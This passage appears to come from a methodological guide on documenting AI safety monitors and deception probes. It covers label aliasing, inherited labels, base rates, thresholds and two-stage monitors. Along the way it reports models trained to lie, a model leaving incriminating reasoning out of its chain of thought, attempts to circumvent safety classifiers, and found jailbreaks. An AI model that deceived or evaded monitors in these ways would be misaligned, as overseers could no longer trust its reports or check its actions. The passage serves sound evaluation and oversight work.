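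Developers should therefore store each labeller's verdict and report contested examples separately. Suppose a monitor flags 76 of the 80 agreed positives in a test set, 9 of the 900 agreed negatives and 8 of the 20 contested transcripts. If the contested transcripts are all positive, the TPR is 84% and the FPR is 1.0%. If they are all negative, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 1.8%. A card that gives both pairs of figures shows readers how much the rates depend on the contested transcripts. A developer who finds the range too wide can start by discussing those 20.

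## Labels that fit more than one property

A test set can have no wrong labels and still fail to show what an instrument measures. Suppose that every deceptive transcript in a dataset came from a prompt telling the model to lie, every honest one came from a prompt telling it to be truthful, and the model always obeyed. The label "deceptive" then fits two properties equally well, that the model lied and that the prompt told it to lie. A probe that detects only the instruction would get a perfect score, yet it would miss any lie the model told without being instructed to. Re-checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

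### The ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem in a small game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters. Each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

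| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher might train a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be truthful. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on new ally trials doesn't distinguish the two labels, since they agree there too.

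On rival trials, the labels are opposites, and the probe's two AUROCs must therefore sum to one. The trials with bit 1 are the positives for the true bit, and the trials with bit 0 are the positives for the prescribed answer. Every pair that counts towards one AUROC therefore counts against the other, and a tie gives each of them half a point. Hence:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

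For example, suppose the probe scores four rival trials. The two with true bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.8, and the two with true bit 0 score 0.7 and 0.9. If each bit 1 trial is paired with each bit 0 trial, the bit 1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals. After training, it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the model's final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUROC does not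 show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth. The low AUROC is itself evidence that the information was still there, because activations with no information about the bit would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

The training labels don't determine which property a probe will follow, so a developer has to test the probe on trials where the two properties would give different labels. At earlier layers of the same model, probes trained on ally trials ranked the rival trials correctly by the true bit. Two other models, trained on the same game, learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. The ally-trained probes on those models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit.

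### Retrained and frozen probes

Aliasing can also make two prompts or two versions of a model look more different than they are. Researchers often train a new probe for each one, so a change in the result may come from the model's activations or from the new probe.

Jayabahu tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and 15 versions of an instruction on how to treat rivals, from a hint that revealing the bit might be unwise to an order to lie without exception. The model's weights stayed the same. When a new probe was trained on ally trials for each version, the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained with one reference version and then frozen, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14. For one version, both the new probe and the frozen one classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe's AUROC was 0.080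 and the frozen one's was 0.986. A researcher who had only the new probe might have concluded that this wording made the model suppress the truth.

A frozen probe is sometimes the worse choice. In a harder version of the game, the prompt doesn't state the bit, so the model has to work it out by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial in the original game and then frozen had AUROCs as low as 0.282 on this version, while new probes reached 1.000. A card that compares checkpoints should therefore state whether the developers retrained the probe for each one, and preferably give both results.

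These experiments have several limits, most of which Jayabahu points out. The main results come from one toy game with single-token answers. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than something the model worked out. The harder version addresses this only partly, since no model Jayabahu tested on it deceived reliably. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of roughly 350), including labelled rival trials, and there was no comparison with equal amounts of data. The experiment therefore shows that the true bit was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It also does not show that aliasing caused the below-chance results that other researchers have reported for deception probes.

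### Labels copied from the generating condition

In practice, a common source of this ambiguity is the inherited label, which a developer copies from the condition that generated an example, without anyone reading the example itself. Some researchers train deception probes this way, by giving a model an honest or a deceptive instruction and using the instruction as the label. If the two instructions are equally common, the label agrees with "the model lied" at this rate:

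agreement = ½ · ((1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction)

On rival trials, Jayabahu found that Gemma-2-9B lied 0% of the time under one honest instruction and 100% of the time under its deceptive counterpart, so its behavior agreed perfectly with the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, for an average agreement of ½ · (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5%. When a model always obeys, the labels are more accurate, but there are no examples that could separate lying from being told to lie.

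A probe may reach a high AUROC on inherited labels without detecting lies. In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that mentioned no value, so none was a lie. Probes on these replies still distinguished the deceptive instructions from the honest ones. Their AUROC was at least 0.989 when the training and test data shared trials, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when they shared neither trials nor wordings.

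The generating condition can also affect the length and style of an example. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a paper mainly about whether judges notice changes in meaning, propose a measure of how much a set of labels can reveal about an instrument:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface predictor

Both terms are corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa. The surface predictors are three simple classifiers. One uses only length, one uses ten counts of features such as punctuation and digits, and one uses short character sequences. If validation power is near zero, a judge that agrees with the labels as well as people do may have learned only surface form.

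Chen and colleagues ran the predictors on five public sets for validating judges and reward models (models that score outputs during training). They also used an inherited set of their own, about overstated scientific claims. In most of the sets, a label records which of two responses is better. "Pair role" in the table means that the label comes from how the dataset's makers built the pair.

| Label set | Origin of labels | Kappa, single responses | Kappa, pairs | Accuracy, pairs |
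|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pair role | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pair role | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Pair role | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 0.068 | No pairs | No pairs |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| Overstated scientific claims | Pair role | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as surface predictors reproducing 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, but the range comes from only four, because HelpSteer2 has no pairs. Guessing would get 50%, so the surface predictors had a real but modest advantage on the public sets. Part of that advantage may come from content rather than form, because short character sequences also carry some content.

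In MT-Bench, surface cues are slightly more visible when a predictor is given both responses at once, with chance-corrected scores of 0.300 for single responses and 0.348 for pairs. The paper argues that the difference is large, but its main example compares 0.30 for single responses, which is corrected for chance, with 67.4% for pairs, which isn't. For RewardBench and RM-Bench, the surface predictors did slightly worse on pairs. A card should still give the result for the format in which people use the judge.

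Chen and colleagues report no human agreement for these sets, so validation power can't be calculated from their results alone. If people agreed with 80% of MT-Bench's labels, the human kappa would be 0.60 and the validation power 0.60 − 0.348, or about 0.25. For the set on scientific claims, validation power is at most 0.007 whatever the human agreement, because kappa can't exceed 1. Even a judge with 99% agreement on that set could be relying entirely on length or style.

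RewardBench shows how an attempt to remove a surface cue can introduce the opposite one. According to Chen and colleagues, its makers required the preferred response to be no longer than the rejected one, so that a model couldn't do well by favouring long answers. The makers can't have applied this rule throughout, because the preferred response is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, but always picking the shorter response is now correct for the other 59.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the control reversed the length bias instead of removing it, although they don't measure the bias without the control. RM-Bench instead combines every pair with three levels of style, and surface predictors do little better than chance on it.

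Having people assign the labels doesn't completely solve the problem either. Among the public sets with pairs, MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, was the easiest for the surface predictors, although Chen and colleagues had expected inherited labels to be easier. One of their explanations is that people prefer answers partly for their length. If so, length is a legitimate cue for a judge that predicts which answer people will like, but it misleads a judge meant to identify the more accurate answer.

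### Labels for deception

Deception is especially hard to label because the same transcript can support several accounts of what the model believed and wanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome, and argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

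First, a behaviour that misleads people may be a habit instead of a strategy. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and a copy made the decisions. The training rewarded a bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Researchers can look for evidence by changing the circumstances, for instance by telling the model that nobody will check the summaries, because a strategy should respond to such changes more than a habit would.

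Second, a model may be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's stiff posture and calm face before having him assure the President that everything was secure. MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But an author who writes dialogue for a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They admit that asking this may draw the model's attention to how artificial the prompt is.

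Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. A dataset maker might label "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini gives a different answer without that prompt. But Gemini rarely gave up the claim under ordinary questioning, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as the original prompt. Smith and colleagues infer that the original prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so the answer may have been honest. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that lied consistently would also keep repeating the claim.

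They also consider five workarounds and judge each of them useful but insufficient alone.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Label known falsehoods instead of deception | No need to establish an intention to mislead | Researchers still have to know what the model believed at the time, and whether lines in a role-play count |
| Take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer | A written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest", so a detector may learn to recognise only written plans |
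| Fine-tune a model to hold a chosen belief or to lie more often | Researchers choose the belief or the behaviour themselves | The training may change only what the model says; if the model hides the belief, researchers can't easily check that it has it |
| Study misbehaviour in realistic tasks | An agent's actions can contradict its statements | Each case has more possible explanations, and many may be reflexes |
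| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | It may work | Researchers need clear examples of strategic deception to find out |

Some combinations of these would be stronger than any one alone. If an agent writes a plan to mislead its user, changes a file and says it hasn't, the plan shows intent and the action contradicts the statement. But a detector tested only on such cases would still be untested on deception without a written plan. Smith and colleagues expect this gap to matter more as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

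### Labelling lies instead

Other researchers have chosen the first workaround. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built tests in which lying means generating statements that the model believes to be false. Researchers using this definition don't have to decide whether the model had a strategy. This removes much of the difficulty with reflexes, because a habitual statement still counts as a lie if the model believes it is false.

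The definition still depends on the model's beliefs, so it doesn't settle the Qwen example. A lie detector should fire if the prompt left Gemini's belief unchanged, but not if the prompt changed it. A researcher who can't tell which happened can't score the detector on that example. Role-play is also still ambiguous, but a developer can reduce the problem by excluding transcripts that read like fiction and stating the exclusion on the card.

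Detecting known falsehoods would not catch every case of strategic deception, although Smith and colleagues write that it would. A model can mislead with statements that are all true, for example by leaving out a risk, which *DECOR*'s experts counted as deception. The loan summaries might contain no false statement either. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a report on a lie-detection contest, notes that many of the contest's lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals or intent. EleutherAI expects such checks to become less effective as models become more capable, because some lies will concern how to weigh evidence.

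Labelling lies is therefore a good choice for detecting lies, as long as the card doesn't call the result a deception detector. Even better, the card can describe the property that the labels directly support. If a dataset maker asks a model a question neutrally and then again under pressure, a precise description would be "the answer contradicts the model's answer to the same question under a neutral prompt". Readers can then decide whether such a contradiction is good evidence of a lie.

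### What to write on the card

The entry on label origin should answer three questions:

- How did each example get its label? If the developers copied it from a prompt, a model's name or a position in a pair, the card should say so, and the dataset should include that information for each example.
- Which other properties agree with the label on this data, and how often?
- Which examples separate those properties from the target property, and how did the instrument score them?

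For a probe that is supposed to detect lies, the answers to the last two questions might draw on this table.

| Property that may coincide with lying | Examples that separate the two |
|---|---|
| The prompt asked for a lie | Lies that the model told without being asked; honest answers despite the request |
| The statement is false | Honest mistakes |
| The model is playing a character | Characters who tell the truth; lies outside any role |
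| The text has a certain length or style | The same words as a lie in one conversation and the truth in another, as in part of FIBS |

Often, few examples separate the two properties. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, half from each instruction, and the model lied in 90% of those with the deceptive instruction and none of the others. The instruction agrees with "the model lied" in 95% of transcripts, so only 50 separate the two, and a test set with 30% of the data would contain about 15 of them. Jayabahu requires at least 25 examples on which the labels disagree, as a rough minimum. That takes 25 / (1 − agreement) test transcripts, which is 500 at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. Even 25 may be too few for a precise result. In all 50 separating transcripts, the model was honest despite the deceptive instruction, so they could show that the probe reacts to the instruction, but not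 whether it detects lies told without that instruction.

For the ally-trained probe on Gemma-2-9B, the entry could read:

> The program that generated each trial copied the secret bit into the label. The bit matches the prescribed answer on all of the roughly 350 training trials, and it matches the model's own answer on at least 99.8% of ally trials. The letter that stands for the answer varies almost independently of the bit. The training data contains no examples that separate the bit from either answer. On about 150 rival trials per test, the final-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model gave the prescribed answer on every rival trial, so these trials can't show whether the probe follows the prescribed answer or the model's own answer.

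A developer who has no separating examples should write "none" and broaden the target property to match. For a probe trained on the obedient model described at the start, the property would become "lies, or prompts that ask for lies". The broader description may discourage some users, but the labels support nothing narrower until the developer finds lies that no prompt requested.

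## Reporting error rates at the threshold in use

A monitor that detects the right property can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 95 of the harmful ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

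### Rare harm and AUROC

If p is the base rate, the share of harmful conversations among all conversations, the share of flags that are right is:

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

With a false positive rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, and 49% of its flags would be correct. The original monitor would reach the same 49% on a service where one conversation in 100 was harmful. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be about as low as the base rate.

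AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show any of this. It is also insensitive to the error rates that matter most here. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, and the part below a false positive rate of 1% adds at most 0.01 to that area. A monitor with the first pair of rates (0.95 and 0.01) can have an AUROC as high as 0.9995, while one with the second pair (0.95 and 0.0001) can have an AUROC as low as 0.95, so a developer who chose by AUROC could end up with 100 times as many false alarms.

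A base rate near one in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI had the model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the new answers automatically. It warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. A labeller that wrongly marked only 0.01% of harmless turns would produce 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the 8.6 estimated.

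The card should therefore state the base rate its author assumed and where it came from. A monitor with low precision can still be useful. If a second model checks the 10,094 flags, it has to read only 1% of the traffic. People would need about 840 hours to check the same flags at five minutes each.

### Choosing the threshold

A card should give the threshold, the rule that produced it, and the data on which the developers applied the rule. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, using the weights from their ranking of 16 classifiers (50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses). If the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, as the group's table of splits indicates, the rule minimises:

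(50 · false alarm rate + 5 · miss rate) / 55

Lowering the threshold then reduces the weighted error only if it prevents more than ten percentage points of misses for each percentage point of false alarms it adds. Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1% and misses 8%. Their weighted errors are 1.55% and 1.64%, so the higher threshold is better under this rule.

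The weights combine how rare attacks are with how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 50 and 5 imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one in 100 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of about 10. If a card states the base rate and the harm ratio separately, operators can decide whether they agree with each.

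Kramár's group originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows the results under both weights for the probe type the group selected for further experiments. The 95% confidence intervals are for the rates under the final weights.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Weight 5 for misses | Interval | Weight 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
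| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.6–0.8% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.23% | 0.7–2.3% | 0.37% |
| Harmless security, short | False alarm | 6.71% | 4–12% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security, multi-turn | False alarm | 11.48% | 6–22% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.58% | 6–12% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Miss | 26.25% | 21–32% | 39.38% |
| Very long attacks | Miss | 3.03% | 1.5–6% | 9.96% |
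| Existing jailbreaks | Miss | 2.41% | Not calculated | 7.67% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | Miss | 42.46% | 38–47% | 69.61% |

Kramár and colleagues don't publish these intervals. Most of the sample sizes used to calculate them were inferred from the decimals of the published rates, like the 61 harmless conversations mentioned earlier. The jailbreak row has no interval because its 17,108 prompts are variants of far fewer attacks. The two columns of rates may come from different training runs, since the group picked the best of 100 runs by the same weighted error.

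The published weighted errors for the two columns are 2.64% and 0.88%, but the second, for a weight of 1, is lower largely because it counts misses less. If both columns use the final weights, their averages are 4.2% and 5.8%, and the order reverses. The 4.2% should equal the published 2.64%, so the group apparently combined some datasets in a way it doesn't describe. Readers can avoid such puzzles if the card gives the separate rates.

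If attacks are as rare as one in 10,000, the probe would be unsuitable for blocking prompts on its own at either threshold. At the rates for short prompts, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flags would be attacks with the final weights, and 3.8% with the earlier weights.

A team can also choose a threshold based on how many flags it can review. In the example with a million conversations, a team that can read 500 flags can review the 95 correct ones and 405 false alarms, so it needs a false positive rate of about 0.04%. This method is easier to explain than a set of weights, but the card still has to report how many attacks the monitor misses at that threshold.

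### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

It takes a large sample to show that a false positive rate is very low. If the true rate is r, the probability that a monitor raises no false alarm on n independent harmless examples is (1 − r)ⁿ. A developer who observes none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies:

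(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim that the false positive rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarm, and a claim of 0.01% needs about 30,000. Even one false alarm among 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. (The rule gives a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

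The plain attention probe for Gemini flagged 0.0% of 812 very long ordinary prompts, which is consistent with any rate up to about 0.37%. On a million such prompts, it might raise anywhere from zero to about 3,700 false alarms. A card should therefore give "0 of 812" as well as the percentage.

Precision is even less certain when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm on 10,000 harmless examples, so its measured false positive rate is 0.01%, with a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. At a base rate of one in 10,000 and a true positive rate of 0.95, the share of flags that are right could be from 15% to 97%, so the developer can't tell from this test whether most flags are right.

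To measure a low false positive rate, developers can run the monitor on 30,000 random conversations and read only the ones it flags, instead of labeling all 30,000 by hand. At a base rate of one in 10,000, about three of the conversations will be harmful, so nearly all of the sample can serve as negatives. Reading the flagged conversations also keeps developers from counting a correctly flagged one as a false alarm. The sample has to come from the people who will use the service, because 30,000 ordinary conversations are weak evidence of how often the monitor will wrongly flag security professionals.

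The true positive rate is harder to measure this way. A random sample would need about a million conversations to include 100 harmful ones, and somebody would have to read them all to find the misses. Developers therefore usually collect or invent positive examples, and the mix they choose can determine the result. The selected Gemini probe would miss 25.5% of attacks in a test set split equally between short attacks and attacks disguised as stories, but only 12% if the set had nine short attacks for every disguised one. The card should give the miss rate and sample size for each kind of attack, since real attackers may use a different mix.

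### Monitors with two stages

Kramár's group tested a system that combines a probe with a language model and uses two thresholds. The system treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, but its weighted error is higher than Flash's (2.64% against 2.04%). Combining the two gave a lower error than either alone, but sending more prompts to Flash beyond that point made the result worse, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. Flash also gave a better trade-off between cost and error than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the group left Pro's reasoning tokens out of its cost.

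The size of the savings is unclear because Kramár and colleagues put the share of prompts sent to Flash at 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The reported cost, a fiftieth of Flash's, would correspond to a share of 2% if the forwarded prompts were of average length. The system is much cheaper than Flash at any of these shares, but a company with a million prompts a day would run Flash 80,000 times a day at 8% and about 30,000 times at 3%. The card should give the share for a stated mix of prompts, preferably a sample of real traffic.

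The error bars are also too wide to establish that the combination is more accurate than Flash alone, because most of the plotted settings have overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals for the probe and for Flash describe different kinds of uncertainty. For the probe, the group estimated how much the test error would vary if it trained another 100 probes and picked the best on validation data. For Flash, which it ran only once, it estimated how much the error would vary with a different test set. The probe's interval leaves out variation from the choice of test set, so it may be too narrow.

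For the combination, the group approximated the error as an average of the two classifiers' errors, weighted by the share of prompts that each handles:

combined error ≈ (1 − f) · probe error + f · Flash error

Here f is the share of prompts sent to Flash. With f = 0.08, the formula gives 2.59%, which is higher than the error of Flash alone. The formula would be right if the system sent Flash random prompts, but it sends the ones on which the probe is least certain. The group used the formula only to calculate error bars, and measured the combined error directly on the test data. Rerunning the complete system on resampled test prompts, and with probes from different training runs, would still be a better way to calculate the error bars.

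A card for a two-stage system needs error rates for the whole system, because readers can't safely work them out from separate tests of each stage. In a simpler design, the first stage only selects conversations and the second makes every final decision. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones, as in the opening example, and passes on 95 harmful and 9,999 harmless conversations. In a separate test on ordinary traffic, the second stage caught 90% of harmful conversations and flagged 1% of harmless ones. Multiplying the rates predicts about 86 correct flags and 100 false alarms, so 46% of flags would be correct.

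The harmless conversations that reach the second stage are unusual, because the first stage flagged them all as harmful. If the second stage flags 20% of them, it raises 2,000 false alarms and only 4% of its flags are correct. The developers have to test the second stage on the material it receives.

Rates for each stage are also necessary because they show where the system fails. In this example, the first stage misses 5 of the 100 harmful conversations, so even a perfect second stage could catch only 95. The second stage misses between 9 and 10 more. If an update to the monitored model lowers the first stage's true positive rate to 0.70, a developer who has only the overall rate would see the decline but not its cause. For the Gemini design, in which the probe can also flag prompts by itself, the card should give the number of prompts and errors in each of the three score ranges.

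### What developers publish about deployed monitors

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, decides whether to block the answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, the first tier includes probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers. For higher-risk uses, these probes can also pause an answer while the system checks whether it is harmful.

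The safeguards section of the general-release card, published in July 2026, contains some of the entries that a user of the monitor would need.

| Entry | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Test data | Borderline or plausibly high-risk production cases, conversations from investigations, and synthetic examples, with validation by experts; no counts |
| Threshold and how OpenAI chose it | Not reported |
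| True positive rate of the whole system | 94.8% for biology, 80.6% for cybersecurity |
| False positive rate | Not reported |
| Confidence intervals | Not reported |
| Results per condition | Separate rates for prompts and for the model's answers; none by kind of attack |
| Rates for each stage | None; the second stage performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5 |
| Base rate | Not reported for this monitor |

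Readers can't estimate from these figures what share of flags are correct (the precision). If one conversation in 10,000 were a harmful cyber request and the monitor caught 80.6% of them, precision would be 0.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 45% at a rate of 0.01%. The monitor may also catch a different share in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult. In every round of its testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited cyber requests. It often needed only hours, although its testers had more access to the safeguards than real attackers would. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

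For biology, the monitor caught 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures are 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it most likely means that the monitor caught at least one of the two messages. If so, and if all three figures cover the same conversations, checking the prompt as well as the answer adds about 5 percentage points for biology but less than 1 for cybersecurity.

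The cybersecurity figure also changed between editions. In the preview edition of June 2026, OpenAI gave 81.6% overall, 71.6% for prompts and 81.0% for answers. The biology figures stayed the same. The monitor, the test set or the scoring may have changed, or repeated runs may have varied slightly. If the test set had 500 cases, the 95% interval around 80.6% would be about 3.5 points either way, so a one-point drop wouldn't by itself be evidence of a worse monitor. Without the number of cases and the test set's version, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

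OpenAI also claims that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The true positive rate can have risen tenfold only if the earlier safeguards caught at most 10% of such activity. Since OpenAI found the second stage comparable to its predecessor, the increase may come from a broader policy or a more sensitive first stage, either of which could also block more harmless requests. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry on a less capable model, but it doesn't say how many are affected. It reports in its card that Sol avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, but that test covers the model's own refusals, not the monitor's blocks.

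Security is one reason for publishing so little. OpenAI describes the public text as a summary of an internal report and says it left out information that could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold detailed miss rates for each kind of attack, which would show attackers which ones are most likely to work, but a weaker reason to withhold the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, the number of test cases or the confidence intervals. A developer could publish those and share the rest with outside evaluators.

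Flag counts are a poor substitute for error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this, along with other tests, as evidence of better alignment. But it also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which could lower the monitor's true positive rate. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 cases for Sol and 40 for Astra, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. To tell whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more, OpenAI would need the monitor's true positive rate on each model.

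Anthropic reports that internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 detected attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate includes only detected cases, so if the monitor missed half of all such attempts, the true rate could be up to 0.02%.

The same problem affects claims that a classifier blocks less often. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports Anthropic's statement that the model's safety classifiers will trigger 85% less often. In the opening example, an 85% reduction would leave 1,514 of the 10,094 flags. Almost all the removed flags would be false alarms, because the monitor correctly flagged only 95 harmful conversations. But the remaining flags could include all 95 of those conversations or none of them.

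A rate for all sessions can also be much lower than the rates for particular groups. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's statement that the model's guardrails trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A tester writing on the personal site seconds0 found that the model's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, or 36%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 45%. The questions weren't a sample of ordinary use, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The tester also warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so even a correct measurement may soon be out of date.

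## Testing whether a probe reads the property it is named for

Error rates show how often a probe is right on a test set, but not what it responds to. A probe for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that somebody is testing it) might respond only to multiple-choice formatting. It would do well on most test sets but fail when a user pasted in a multiple-choice question from an old exam.

Developers can check for this with four tests. A text-only baseline takes the least work because it doesn't need the model, and a control task needs only stored activations. Deleting a suspected cue means running the model again on edited prompts. Steering and ablation take the most work, since developers have to change the activations while the model generates text and then grade the results.

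### A baseline that reads only the text

A developer can train an ordinary text classifier on the probe's labels. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the wording. The classifier can start with length and punctuation, but vocabulary usually predicts the labels better. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an easily copied procedure. The researchers trained text classifiers on the same splits as the probe, using four inputs: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and length alone. They weighted the word counts by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in most texts, and used the best of the four classifiers as the baseline.

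Some probes barely beat simple text classifiers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a gap of only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC between the probe and a TF-IDF classifier for sycophantic answers from Gemma-3-12B.

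Other probes easily outperform a text baseline. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of these items, depending on the classifier and dataset, and the baseline caught at least 21.6 percentage points fewer in all six comparisons.

A text baseline has to read the same text as the probed model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did only slightly better than a text classifier before the model had reasoned about its decision, and much better afterwards. But the classifier read only the prompt, so the comparison shows only that the extra information wasn't in the prompt. The model may have written that information out in its reasoning.

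A developer whose probe passes can write that it predicts the label on this data better than vocabulary and length do. The probe could still be relying on subtler features of the text, which a language model reading the same transcript might pick up. A probe that fails may still be a usable monitor, although the word counter would need less compute. Comparing the two on new data is also useful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the best probe on datasets from other sources.

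### Control tasks

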